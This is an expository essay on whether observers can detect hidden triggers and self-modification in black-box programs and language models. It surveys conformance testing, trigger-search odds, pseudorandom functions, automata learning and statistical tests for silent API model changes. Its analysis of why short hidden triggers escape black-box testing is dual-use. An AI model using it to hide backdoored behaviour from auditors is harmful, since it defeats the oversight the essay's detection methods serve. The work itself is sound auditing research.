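This much testing is needed to rule out every machine of a given size, but a particular machine may be much easier to detect. For example, any run of five numbers would expose a machine that switches after its fourth input. Each test also has to begin from the starting state, so the observer needs either a fresh copy every time or a reset that undoes the machine's changes to itself, including any rewritten rule.

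Self-modification makes m larger. A system that switches among k variants of n states each can behave like a machine with k·n states, and if the observer has a hypothesis about only one variant, the exponent becomes (k − 1)n + 1. With ten states per variant and five inputs, a system that never rewrites itself needs at most 500 tests, one with a single alternative version of its programme needs at most 4.9 billion, and one with two alternatives needs at most about 5 × 10¹⁶.

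The observer also needs a value for the maximum, which *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) notes is hard to estimate in practice. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, go further, calling the long-standing interest in suites of this kind "somewhat surprising". Each extra yes-or-no variable in a programme can double the number of states, so an outsider rarely has grounds for assuming that m is only slightly larger than n.

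Vaandrager and Melse instead assume that every state of the real machine lies within d inputs of a state the observer already knows how to reach, however many states the machine has. They proved that several established methods, including the W-method, are complete for all machines of this kind, with d replacing m − n in the length of the tests. Three other established methods are not. In the parity example, the 10,000 tests for two-state machines also cover every machine whose other states are all one input from the start, and such a machine can have up to 101 states. The distance assumption also seems more natural for self-modification, since an observer may be able to guess how long a trigger is without knowing how many versions of the programme exist. The number of tests still grows by a factor of 100 with each extra step of distance.

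Another way to save effort is to leave out inputs that seem irrelevant. Kruger and colleagues give the example of a drinks machine that takes one-euro coins and has buttons for coffee, espresso and tea, but never dispenses tea. For a hypothesis with two states and a real machine with up to four, the W-method produces 112 tests. If the tester leaves tea and espresso out of the middle part of each test, only 12 remain, and they still reveal that the hypothesis is wrong. But none of the 12 uses the tea button, so they would miss any change that tea triggered. Kruger and colleagues acknowledge that a tester can't check from outside whether an input is really irrelevant. Their method mixes several shortened suites and uses more of whichever has been finding errors. This helps to find ordinary mistakes faster, but it doesn't guarantee finding a trigger that someone has hidden.

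### The odds of hitting a trigger

Most observers test only a sample of inputs. If they choose numbers from 0 to 99 at random, each question has a 1% chance of being 37. The probability that fifty questions all miss it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. Reducing that probability below 5% takes 299 questions, and reducing it below 1% takes 459. Sending every number once would take 100 questions and be certain to include 37.

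Longer triggers are much harder to find. Moore's paper included *combination lock* machines, which behave differently only after receiving the right sequence of inputs. Suppose the parity machine changes its rule when it receives three particular numbers in a row. At each position in a random sequence, the chance that the next three inputs match is 1 in 100³, or one in a million. An observer sending random inputs would need about 693,000 of them for an even chance of triggering the change and about 3 million for a 95% chance. A carefully arranged list can contain every possible run of three numbers exactly once in 1,000,002 inputs, which would take about twelve days to send at one a second. The list works only if the trigger is three consecutive numbers. Ruling out every machine whose hidden states lie up to three inputs from the start would take 100⁴, or 100 million, separate tests.

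The size of the input set matters as much as the length of the trigger. Language models receive text as fragments of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ sequences of three. Trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 4,000 years.

Even a little information about the trigger can improve an observer's odds. If the observer is told that it consists of three equal numbers, a hundred short tests are enough. Behaviour alone doesn't provide this information unless the trigger has already been activated.

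### When there is enough evidence but too much computing to do

Even with enough evidence to determine a program's logic, an observer may have no practical way of working it out.

Turing's Manchester challenge has an exact form of this kind. In *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986), Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali defined a *pseudorandom function*, a rule F that anyone can compute quickly with a short secret key but that looks completely random to anyone without it. To test it, an investigator sends inputs of their choice to a box that contains either F, with a randomly chosen key, or a truly random table of answers, and then guesses which one it is. The function is pseudorandom if, for every investigator D with a reasonable amount of computing time,

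|Pr(D guesses "F" when the box contains F) − Pr(D guesses "F" when the box contains the random table)|

is negligible. "Reasonable" means that the time grows no faster than some power of the key's length, and "negligible" means that the difference eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any such power.

Such an investigator can't predict the answer to an untried input noticeably better than by guessing. Nobody can predict the next entry in a random table, so an investigator who could predict F could tell it from a random table. This is Turing's challenge, with the investigator free to choose every input.

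The construction starts from a generator that turns a random key into a string twice as long that also looks random. To compute F, the programme reads the input one binary digit at a time. At each digit it applies the generator to its current string, then keeps the left half of the result if the digit is 0 and the right half if it is 1. A sixteen-figure decimal number fits into 54 binary digits, so 54 applications of the generator replace a table with 10¹⁶ entries. This result concerns what happens as keys get longer, so it doesn't establish that any single programme, including Turing's, was unpredictable.

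Pseudorandom functions also make self-modification harder to recognise. A program could feed the question and a running count of questions into such a function. It would then give different answers to a repeated question, and no practical test could distinguish those answers from coin tosses, even though the code and the rule behind them never changed. Turing's remark about a machine that takes its choices from the digits of π was an informal version of the same idea.

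In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989), Kearns and Valiant consider an observer who sees a finite machine's yes-or-no answers to random inputs and has to predict further answers slightly better than chance. They prove that a fast general method for doing this would break RSA, a widely used encryption system, and solve several related problems, including factoring certain large numbers.

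The argument relies on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An attacker can encrypt random bits to produce as many examples as they like of encrypted messages paired with the original bits. Kearns and Valiant showed that a finite machine of moderate size can do the decryption if each example also includes some numbers that the attacker can calculate in advance. A method that could learn any such machine from examples would therefore learn to decrypt messages without the secret key.

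Their result does not cover an observer who can choose the inputs. Such an observer can use fast learning algorithms if they can also reset the machine and obtain counterexamples to wrong hypotheses. But these algorithms are fast only relative to the number of states, and a pseudorandom function written out as a table of states would be astronomically large, so choosing the inputs does not help the observer identify it.

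### How the assumptions stand after 2026

Both hardness results depend on unproved assumptions. Pseudorandom functions exist if and only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) explains that secure cryptography requires one-way functions, but that nobody has proved that any exist.

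In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part conditions can be true. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes a new algorithm that counts all the solutions of such formulas in less than exponential time. One-way functions don't need the hypothesis, because a problem can take less than exponential time and still be infeasible to solve. For example, a running time of 2 to the power √n is less than exponential, but for n = 10,000 it comes to 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The refutation does rule out some stronger assumptions, such as the assumption that reversing a function can take fully exponential time even if its circuit is no larger than a fixed multiple of its input.

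The assumptions behind Kearns and Valiant's theorem are more exposed, because they concern particular problems in number theory. In November, Google's Cogentic system proved a better limit on the time needed to factor a number N. Mathematicians write such limits as L[a, c], which is roughly

exp(c · (ln N)ᵃ · (ln ln N)¹⁻ᵃ).

With a = 1 the time is exponential in the number of digits, and with a = 0 it grows as a power of that number. According to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026), the new proof improves L[1/2, 1], which had stood since 1992, to L[1/3, 105]. The best practical method already seemed to run at a = 1/3, though without a full proof. Factoring therefore remains hard in the sense that Kearns and Valiant need, at least for an observer without a large quantum computer. A method that Peter Shor published in 1994 would make factoring easy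 on such a computer.

The news of 5 December is harder to assess. OpenAI and Anthropic jointly said they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not say which algorithms were affected. They said the weaknesses don't affect the American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Those standards replace older public-key systems, so the weaknesses are probably in the older systems. RSA may or may not be affected. thezvi reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that two days earlier Google and Mozilla had announced a move away from P-256, which relies on a problem about elliptic curves, whereas RSA relies on factoring. Rumours of a fast way to factor had also circulated in November. According to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026), the computer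 scientist Scott Aaronson, who had passed them on, later wrote that what he was nearly certain of fell well short of a fast factoring method.

The conclusion about learning finite machines could still hold even if RSA were broken. In the simplest encryption systems based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), decryption means keeping a running total, which a finite machine of moderate size can do, so the attacker's argument works as before. Anthropic's papers of 30 November describe a quantum attack on some *structured* lattice problems that is faster than earlier methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. thezvi quotes the company as saying that three of its four papers raised its confidence in *unstructured* lattices, the kind the simple systems use.

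The case for pseudorandom functions is stronger. One of the post-quantum standards relies on hash functions, which scramble data into short fingerprints, and it can be secure only if one-way functions exist. Nothing announced so far threatens it. It's reasonable to keep assuming that some short, fast programmes are impossible to predict in practice, though with less confidence about any particular example.

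### Limits on size and running time

Moore's construction can add any number of states, but a real programme has to fit into a finite amount of storage and produce its answers in a finite amount of time. If the observer knows those limits, only finitely many candidates remain.

As a point about evidence, this is correct and important. Turing's programme used 1,000 units of storage, or 40,000 bits, so there were at most 2 to the power 40,000 programmes it could have been. Learning theory has a simple formula for such cases. Suppose there are H candidates and the observer asks

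(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

random questions. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits all the answers is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs. With both ε and δ at 1%, about 2.8 million answers are enough. At two seconds each, that is 64 days, compared with over 600 million years for a complete table. An observer who had collected those answers would have enough information to predict the machine 99% of the time.

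The calculation assumes that one rule produced all the answers. If the program can change itself, the observer has to treat a whole session with a fresh copy as a single example, and so needs 2.8 million sessions rather than 2.8 million answers. A rule inferred with a 1% error rate could also miss many rare triggers. Reducing the error rate to one in a million would take 28 billion examples.

The larger problem is that the formula doesn't explain how to find a programme that fits. Checking 2 to the power 40,000 candidates one by one is infeasible, and a pseudorandom function is by definition a short, fast programme that no quicker search can find. Knowing that the programme is short and fast therefore doesn't help in the worst case. A theorem by Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass connects this problem to cryptography. It concerns the length of the shortest programme that can produce a given string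 of digits within a set time. Eurasia Review's *Randomness Theory Could Hold Key To Internet Security* gives the example of a long string of alternating 1s and 2s, which a very short programme can produce, while a random-looking string may have no description shorter than itself. Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if this length is hard to compute for typical strings, in a precise sense. If observers had a reliable, fast way to detect the short programmes behind data, secure cryptography would be impossible.

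Most programs are not built to resist analysis, so the reply often works better in practice than the worst case suggests. An observer who expects a simple rule and finds one that predicts well has made progress. But a hidden trigger adds very little to a program's size or running time. A trigger made of three numbers from 0 to 99 needs 20 bits for the numbers, plus a few instructions to check for them and switch rules. Knowing the size of the parity machine's program only to the nearest kilobyte would leave room for the numbers in about 400 such triggers.

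## Reconstructing the rules by experiment, before and after an unannounced change

In *active automata learning*, an observer chooses which inputs to send to a system and builds a state-machine model of it from the responses. The classic method is the L* algorithm, which Angluin (1987) described in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*. L* assumes that the system stays the same throughout.

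### The L* algorithm

L* uses two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner asks how the system responds to a sequence of inputs from its starting state. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete hypothesis and either is told it is correct or receives a *counterexample*, an input sequence for which the hypothesis and the system give different outputs. Angluin imagined a teacher who knows the system and can answer both. The original algorithm learned machines that accept or reject whole strings, so the learner asked in a membership query whether the machine accepted a given string. For a Mealy machine, the learner asks for outputs instead.

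The learner keeps the answers in an *observation table*. Each row stands for a sequence the learner sends first, each column for what it sends next, and each entry is the last output. Suppose the learner uses only three of the parity machine's inputs, 4, 15 and 37, and a reset restores the even rule before every query. The first table looks like this.

| Sent first | then 4 | then 15 | then 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
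| nothing | yes | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | no |
| 15 | yes | no | no |
| 37 | no | yes | yes |

The top row describes the starting state. The rows for 4 and 15 match it, so the learner provisionally assumes that these inputs don't change the machine's state. The row for 37 matches no known state, so the learner adds a second state, reached by 37, and tries each input from there. The three new rows (37 then 4, 37 then 15, and 37 twice) are all no, yes, yes, which matches the second state. The table is now *closed*, because each input from a known state leads to a row that matches a known state.

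A closed table describes a machine. Each distinct row is a state, its entries give the outputs, and the matching rows show where each input leads. Here the table gives the correct machine, with states E and O, and took 21 entries to complete. With all 100 numbers as inputs, the finished table would have 201 rows and 100 columns, or 20,100 entries.

L* didn't need a counterexample here, and it never does for a two-state machine if the columns include each input on its own, because the other state is always one input away and one more input tells the two apart. A three-state machine can require a counterexample. An example is one of the rival explanations of the parity transcript, a machine that switches to the odd rule after its second odd number. If the inputs are 4 and 15, the first three rows (nothing, 4 and 15) are all yes, no. The table is closed with a single state, so the learner proposes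 the even rule and the teacher rejects it. A possible counterexample is 15, 15, 4, because the even rule predicts yes for the final 4 and the machine outputs no.

As *On Learning Nominal Automata with Binders* (2019) describes it, the learner then adds the counterexample and all its beginnings to the rows that stand for states. The rows for "nothing" and "15" are still identical, but adding another 15 to each sequence leads to different rows. The table is therefore not *consistent*, because two sequences that seemed to reach the same state lead to different states after the same input. The learner fixes this by adding a column for the input sequence that exposed the difference, 15 then 4.

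| Sent first | then 4 | then 15 | then 15 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | yes | no | yes |
| 15 | yes | no | no |
| 15, 15 | no | yes | no |

The three rows are now different and give the three states.

As *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) explains, Angluin proved that this process always ends with the smallest correct machine, in a time that grows only as a power of the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. For the original accept-or-reject version, lecture notes from the University of Oxford (2017) give a limit for a machine with m states and |Σ| inputs whose longest counterexample has length n. The learner needs at most m equivalence queries and

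m²(1 + |Σ|) + m log n

membership queries. With ten states, five inputs and counterexamples of up to 1,000 inputs, that is about 700 membership queries.

### Why real systems can't answer equivalence queries

Only somebody who already knows the program can answer an equivalence query, and an observer with access to such a person would do better to ask for the program itself. In practice, the observer has to replace the query with more tests. An observer who knows an upper limit on the number of states can use a complete test suite. But judging by the earlier figure of 12,500 tests for ten states and five inputs, checking the hypothesis can take far more work than building it.

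Random tests are cheaper and give a weaker guarantee. Angluin (1987), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, compared equivalence queries with random sampling of this kind. Suppose the observer accepts the i-th hypothesis if it correctly predicts

(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) / ε

randomly chosen sequences. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis that the observer finally accepts is wrong on at most a fraction ε of sequences chosen in the same way. With both δ and ε at 1%, the first hypothesis has to pass 530 tests and the tenth has to pass 1,154. But a trigger that turns up in fewer than 1% of random sequences can escape them all. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) puts the general limit plainly: when tests replace the equivalence query, the learner's model is sure to match the system only on the sequences that the learner actually sent.

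Testing of this kind also takes most of the effort. Ferreira, Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning*, ran L* and three newer algorithms nearly two million times and found that the search for counterexamples used 66.3% of all tests on average. The newer algorithms need fewer membership queries in theory, but none of the four was consistently the best, apparently because luck in finding counterexamples mattered more. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *State Matching and Multiple References in Adaptive Active Automata Learning*, note that a machine with only 31 states and 22 different inputs can take several million inputs to learn.

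### Reconstructing game-playing programmes

Most programs have too many states to list, but an observer can instead try to write a program that behaves the same way. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twelve language models could do this. The hidden targets were 75 programs, fifteen for each of five games: poker, the snake game BattleSnake, and the strategy games Halite, RoboCode and RobotRumble. Other language models had written these programs for tournaments, in 29 to 443 lines of code each.

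Each attempt had five rounds. In every round, the model received records of 20 games that the target had played, and had 30 steps to analyse them and revise its reconstruction. It could also use up to five probes. The model couldn't put the target into a position of its choice, so it had to program each probe as an opponent that would steer the game towards revealing positions.

To score a reconstruction, Rahmani and colleagues gave it positions from games that the model had not seen and compared its moves with the target's. The distance between two moves runs from 0 for identical moves to 1. In poker, betting 90 chips when the target bet 100 is a small error, while folding is a large one. If D₀ is the average distance for the simple programme that every model started with, and D is the average distance in the model's best round, then the share of the distance that the model closed is

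1 − D/D₀.

The results ranged from 34% for GPT-oss-120b to 72% for GPT-5. Nearly complete reconstructions were rare. GPT-5.5 at its low reasoning setting produced the most, closing at least 99% of the distance for 7 of the 75 targets. These figures slightly overstate the models' performance because they count the best round. Depending on the model, between 16% and 55% of targets ended with a worse reconstruction than an earlier round had produced.

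One BattleSnake attempt shows how models reached their better inferences. GPT-5 suspected that the target always moved towards the nearest food, but found a position where the target went up when this rule would have sent it left. It looked at the whole board, then at positions where two moves brought the snake equally close to food. It concluded that the target rules out unsafe moves, heads for the nearest food and breaks ties by moving vertically. Such a conclusion is useful even if the target's code is different. When Rahmani and colleagues asked models to write programs to beat the targets, the programs won more often when the models had a reconstruction than when they had no information, and more often still when they had the real source code.

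Probing made little difference on average. Rahmani and colleagues compared attempts with and without probes for four models in five games, and report that probes helped in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game. The count seems slightly lower from their table of average distances, where attempts with probes did worse in five. The average gain was 0.052 for DeepSeek v4 Pro, 0.013 for GPT-5 and close to zero for the other two models. These small gains could be due to chance, because most models made only one attempt at each target, and repeated attempts with one model varied a good deal in three of the five games.

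The quality of the probes seems to explain part of the difference. GPT-5 wrote a cautious snake that would survive a long time and so expose the target to many situations, whereas GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing. Better software and more reasoning had a clearer effect. GPT-5.5's average distance fell from 0.15 to 0.12 when it worked in OpenAI's Codex instead of the benchmark's minimal software, and to 0.08 when it also used a higher reasoning setting. Newer models would therefore probably beat the 72% figure.

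### Watching and asking

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, found a larger benefit from choosing the inputs. They used an older model, GPT-4o, and simpler black boxes: short programs that process lists of numbers, rules for forming strings (such as some As followed by the same number of Bs), and an equation from economics with hidden weights. Given random examples, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten, even with up to 100 available. A Bayesian method, which gives each candidate rule a probability and updates it after every example, kept improving, so the extra examples contained useful evidence that GPT-4o failed to extract.

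GPT-4o did improve steadily when it began with ten random examples and could then ask up to 50 questions of its own. Much of the benefit seems to have come from making a guess and testing it, rather than from choosing informative questions. When Geng and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same questions and answers as a finished list, without the reasoning that had led to them, it did worse than when it had asked the questions itself. The questions were also not consistently more useful to the Bayesian method than random examples. When GPT-4o had only watched the list programmes, 17 of a sample of 20 failures involved an unnecessarily complicated rule.

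Probes helped much less in RevengeBench, probably in part because its models were already testing guesses without them, by running each reconstruction against the recorded games. Another likely reason is that GPT-4o could ask about almost any input, whereas a RevengeBench model could influence the target only by playing against it. The studies also measured success differently. Geng and colleagues mostly had a language model grade a written description of the rule, while Rahmani and colleagues compared actual moves.

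The targets in both studies did not change. In RevengeBench, clearing GPT-5's history after each round reduced its result from 72% to 67%, so the old evidence helped. If the target had rewritten itself after round two, some of that evidence would have described a programme that no longer existed.

### When the answers conflict

Ferreira and colleagues define a conflict as an answer that contradicts an earlier one in a way that no model of the assumed kind can express, so whether two answers conflict depends on the kind of model the observer assumes. In the parity machine's transcript, the two different answers to 4 rule out any fixed mapping from numbers to answers, but a machine with two states can give both. Outputs contradict every Mealy machine only if they differ for the same sequence of inputs from the same starting state.

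The parity machine provides such a case, because its restart button leaves the rewritten rule in place. If 4 is the first input after a restart, the machine answers yes before the change and no after it. If the observer believes that the button restores the starting state, these answers conflict, and no number of hidden states can reconcile them.

L* handles this badly. Suppose it fills in the table from before, using this button as its reset. It sends 4, 15 and 37 in separate runs and correctly records yes, no, no. The third query changes the rule permanently, so every later entry comes from the odd rule, and the rows for 4, 15 and 37 all read no, yes, yes. The learner then proposes a machine that follows the even rule for one input after each restart and the odd rule from then on, though no such machine ever existed. A test soon gives a counterexample, because 4 now produces no immediately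 after a restart. But the learner has already recorded yes for 4, and L* has no procedure for removing an entry.

The usual way to deal with conflicting answers is to repeat every query and keep the majority answer. This works against occasional random errors if there are enough repeats, but each repeat adds another test. It doesn't help with a lasting change, because a query repeated ten times after the change will get the new answer ten times.

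Ferreira and colleagues instead keep the evidence separate from the algorithm that interprets it, in an *observation tree*. The tree begins at the starting state and has a branch for each input tried, labelled with the output, with further branches for the inputs that followed. A component called the *Reviser* maintains the tree and sits between the learner and the system. When the learner sends a query, the Reviser returns the result from the tree if it is there, and otherwise runs a test and stores the result.

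If a new result conflicts with the tree, the Reviser updates the tree and sends the learner an instruction to *prune*, meaning to discard conclusions based on the old answer. The simplest way is to restart the learner, which requires no new tests because the learner can rebuild its table from the answers still in the tree. This works for any learner that works with Angluin's imagined teacher, including L*.

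The Reviser also needs a policy for choosing between two conflicting answers. It can keep the *most recent* answer and delete the part of the tree that grew from the old one, or it can keep every answer, count how often each has occurred, and give the learner the *most frequent*. Suppose 4 had produced "yes" in twenty runs before the parity machine changed. The first "no" would replace it under the most-recent policy, but under the most-frequent policy the learner would keep receiving "yes" until "no" had also occurred twenty times.

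The better choice depends on why the answers conflict. If the system has changed, the latest answer reflects the current rule. If the system hasn't changed but gives a wrong answer one time in twenty, the most-recent policy will store a wrong answer about as often, while the most-frequent policy will very rarely store one. The observer can't tell from a single conflict which situation they are in.

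Even the most-recent policy can produce a rule the machine never followed. Suppose the tree contains the even rule's answers to all 100 numbers. After the change, all of them are out of date, but when the machine answers no to 4, the Reviser corrects only the branch that begins with 4. A learner using this tree would conclude that the machine says yes to every even number except 4. The other 99 answers stay wrong until something prompts the Reviser to test them again.

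Ferreira and colleagues recognise that old answers need rechecking. They tried reserving between 20% and 99% of tests for the oldest answers in the tree and found no significant effect on success. Their test suites already rechecked old answers, because every long test repeats the shorter sequences it begins with. But the targets in these trials were fixed, so an old answer was no more likely to be wrong than a new one. Rechecking would probably matter more for a target that had changed.

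### Results under noise, and missing results for change

The main experiments used 36 machines, with between 4 and 66 states, that earlier researchers had inferred from real systems, including bank cards and network software. Ferreira and colleagues added random errors to either the inputs or the outputs, at three levels, and ran each combination of settings 100 times. The conflict-aware method found the correct machine in 95.5% of runs, compared with 79.5% for the usual method of repeated queries. The Reviser kept the most recent answer, but the final model was the hypothesis that had come up most often during the run, which gave some protection against recent errors.

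The gap was widest for larger machines with more noise. For OpenSSH, a programme for logging in to remote computers, the standard method succeeded in 17 of 100 runs at the middle level of input noise, even with its best settings, while the conflict-aware method succeeded in all 100. With very little noise, both methods usually succeeded, and the standard method often used fewer tests.

The paper presents the method as a way to handle changing systems too, but the target doesn't change in any of its experiments, and Ferreira and colleagues leave that case for future work. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the method on a self-modifying system, because random errors are scattered through the evidence, while a rule change can make all the evidence gathered before it misleading. The 95.5% figure doesn't measure how often the method would recover from such a change.

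They also exclude adversarial changes, such as those an attacker makes to mislead the learner. Self-modification can cause similar trouble without an attacker. If the learner's own tests trigger further changes, the latest answers may be out of date by the time the learner has built a hypothesis from them.

Some evidence about change comes from a different kind of model. *Online Identification of IT Systems through Active Causal Learning* (2025) presents a method that estimates the functions by which one part of an IT system affects another, and chooses interventions to improve the estimates. In one experiment, the system changed between steps 10 and 11. The estimated model's error jumped at step 11, but by step 21 the model closely matched the new behaviour. This shows that a learner can recover from a single change by continuing to experiment. The method would presumably not have kept up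 with a system that changed every five steps.

### Starting from the old model

A change often leaves much of a program as it was, so the observer can save effort by starting from a model of the old version, an approach called *adaptive* learning. Ferreira, van Heerdt and Silva (2022), in *Tree-Based Adaptive Model Learning*, store the old model as a classification tree. Each fork holds a test sequence, and each leaf holds an input sequence that leads to one known state. To find out which state a new sequence leads to, the learner runs it followed by the test at the first fork, takes the branch that matches the result, and repeats this at each fork until it reaches a leaf.

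After a change, the learner sends the sequence stored at each leaf through the tree again. It deletes any leaf that its sequence no longer reaches, then continues ordinary learning from what remains. In the experiments, the target was a randomly generated machine that changed slightly after 10,000 queries, for example by gaining a state or having a transition redirected. To learn the new version, the method needed 25% to 30% fewer queries than the best earlier adaptive method.

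The learner must know when the change happened so that it can recheck the leaves. This requirement is reasonable for software with numbered releases. For the parity machine, a version number that went from 1 to 2 would be enough. Without such a record, the learner could recheck at regular intervals, but each recheck requires queries, and a change could still happen between rechecks.

Kruger and colleagues have since made the old model more useful. Their method, adaptive L#, compares each state the learner has found with the states of a *reference model*, which may be an earlier version of the system. If a state behaves like one in the reference model, the learner reuses the tests that distinguish that reference state from the others, even if different inputs lead to the two states. Earlier methods relied on the old input sequences for reaching each state, so a change near the start of the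 machine could make most of the old model useless.

The experiments used six machines from real protocols, each altered in fourteen ways, with the original as the reference. For one kind of alteration, a version of the 2022 tree-based method took 114.8 million inputs in total over 30 repetitions, only slightly fewer than the 123.5 million that the algorithm it builds on needed to learn the machines from scratch. Adaptive L# took 1.2 million, compared with 101.7 million for the algorithm it extends. Adaptive L# needed fewer inputs than learning from scratch for every kind of alteration, though the saving was sometimes much smaller.

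A misleading reference can still make learning take more inputs. One alteration joined the original machine to a heavily scrambled copy of itself. Adaptive L# accepts approximate matches between states, and it sometimes matched scrambled states with original ones, so it needed 141.1 million inputs. A simpler version that accepted only exact matches needed 36.8 million. Kruger and colleagues suggest ignoring matches below some level of similarity, but don't yet know how to set that level.

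They also proved that if a system is identical to the reference model except that it may start in a different state, the learner needs no equivalence query to find every state the system can still reach. A self-modifying system fits this description if the observer already has a model of the whole larger machine, including the rules for switching. After 37, for instance, the parity machine is the same two-state machine starting from O. An observer who has learned only the even rule has a much worse reference, since the odd rule gives the opposite answer to every number.

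Having several references can also help. For the machine that joined the original to a scrambled copy, supplying both parts as references reduced the total from 141.1 million inputs to 35.3 million. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* considers using adaptive learning to build up a collection of models, where each implementation already learned can help with the next. An observer of a system that moves among a few versions of its program could keep a similar collection. These methods still need a working reset and still have to look for counterexamples by testing.

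### Abilities that disappear

In *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022) also start from an old model, in this case of an agent that makes plans. For each action, the model lists when the agent can take it and what effects it will have. In one of their examples, a planetary rover could collect a rock sample whenever its battery was at least half full. After an update, it needs a full battery, and mission planners who don't know this will send it on trips that fail.

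A new ability is easier to notice than a lost one. If the rover did something that the old model ruled out, a single observation would expose the change. But if the rover can no longer collect samples on half a battery, an observer may only see it collect them on a full battery, which is consistent with the old model.

To find abilities an agent has lost, Nayyar and colleagues compare the number of steps it takes between two situations with the number the old model would need. They assume the agent always takes the shortest route to its goal, so if it takes more steps than the old model would, it has probably lost a shortcut. They then treat the parts of the old model that could explain the difference as uncertain, and settle them by asking the agent what would happen if it tried particular actions in particular situations.

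In a rover model with 402 entries, half of which had changed, the method needed an average of 61 queries, while learning from scratch needed 316 to reach the same accuracy. The method started with only ten observed actions by the changed agent. Its accuracy fell as more of the model changed, and in some tests where everything had changed, it got only about half of the entries right. The method finds the correct value for any entry it investigates, but it investigates an entry only if an observation prompts it to. The remaining errors are old values that no observation contradicted, much like the 99 outdated answers in the observation tree.

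The method also needs more than black-box access. It assumes that the observer can see the agent's whole situation, that the agent never acts at random, and that a simulator can place the agent in any situation a query describes. The simulator runs only the current version of the agent, so the observer can repeatedly test what the rover does beside a rock when its battery is half charged, but can't run the earlier version that would have picked the rock up.

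## Detecting that a system has changed

The adaptive methods above work best when the observer knows that a change has happened, and roughly when. An observer cannot infer a change from conflicting answers alone if the system also makes random errors. If the parity machine gave a wrong answer one time in twenty, an observer who sent it the number 4 a hundred times should expect about five wrong answers even if its rule never changed.

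Language models are random by design. A model writes its answer in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software draws one. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the software should always pick the most likely one, but answers can still vary because a provider processes many users' requests together and the batch size slightly affects the arithmetic. An observer therefore has to check whether the distribution of answers has changed.

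### Comparing two batches of answers

In a *two-sample test*, the observer collects one batch of answers now and another later, then calculates the *p-value*, which is how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise if both batches came from the same distribution.

One way to calculate the p-value is a *permutation test*. Suppose an observer asks the same question five times in March and five times in April, and gets five yeses followed by five noes. If nothing has changed, the dates are irrelevant, and every division of the ten answers into two groups of five was equally likely. There are 252 such divisions, and only two put all the yeses in one group and all the noes in the other. The p-value is 2/252, or 0.8%, so a change is a much better explanation than chance. With one yes in March and one no in April, every division gives the same difference and the p-value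 is 100%, so a single altered answer is no evidence of change unless the observer already knows how much the answers vary.

The observer chooses the false-alarm rate, often 5%. The *power* of the test is the probability that it detects a real change. It depends on the size of the change and the size of the batches. To detect a rise in the frequency of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.6 with 80% power, the observer needs about 385 answers in each batch.

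Someone who controls the system can reduce the noise by fixing its random seeds, the numbers that determine the outcome of random draws. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits its own weights overnight and compares each edited copy with the previous night's version. Both versions do the same tasks with the same seeds, so much of the chance variation cancels out. The software labels any difference within two standard errors as noise, because an agent left to itself tests only a handful of tasks and mistakes chance differences for real ones. An outside observer usually can't fix the seeds and has to collect more answers.

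Comparing free text also requires a measure of how different two batches are. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If k(y, y′) is that count, the distance between the earlier distribution P and the later distribution Q is

(average k within P) + (average k within Q) − 2 × (average k between P and Q).

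If P and Q are the same, the averages are equal and the distance is zero. If answers agree more within each batch than between batches, the distance is positive. A permutation test then shows whether the distance is too large to be due to chance.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking for the continuation of a Wikipedia snippet, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt. The test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been compressed to save memory or given a hidden watermark. They also tried it on 31 commercial *endpoints* (the addresses at which providers serve a model) that offered Meta's open Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

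### Tracking log-probabilities

An audit that costs a dollar becomes expensive when it is run every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a less expensive method that gets more information from each answer. Some providers return the token that the software drew and the *log-probabilities* (logarithms of the probabilities) of the most likely tokens. The observer then sees part of the distribution directly instead of estimating it from many draws.

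The prompt is the single letter "x", and the observer asks for a single token in reply. Each reply comes with between 5 and 20 log-probabilities, which fluctuate slightly from one request to the next, so the observer repeats the request and averages them. If n different tokens appear in the lists, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the earlier and later batches, the test uses

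S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.

When a token is missing from a reply's list, the method assigns it the lowest value in that list, since its true value can't be higher. A permutation test on the pooled replies then gives the p-value.

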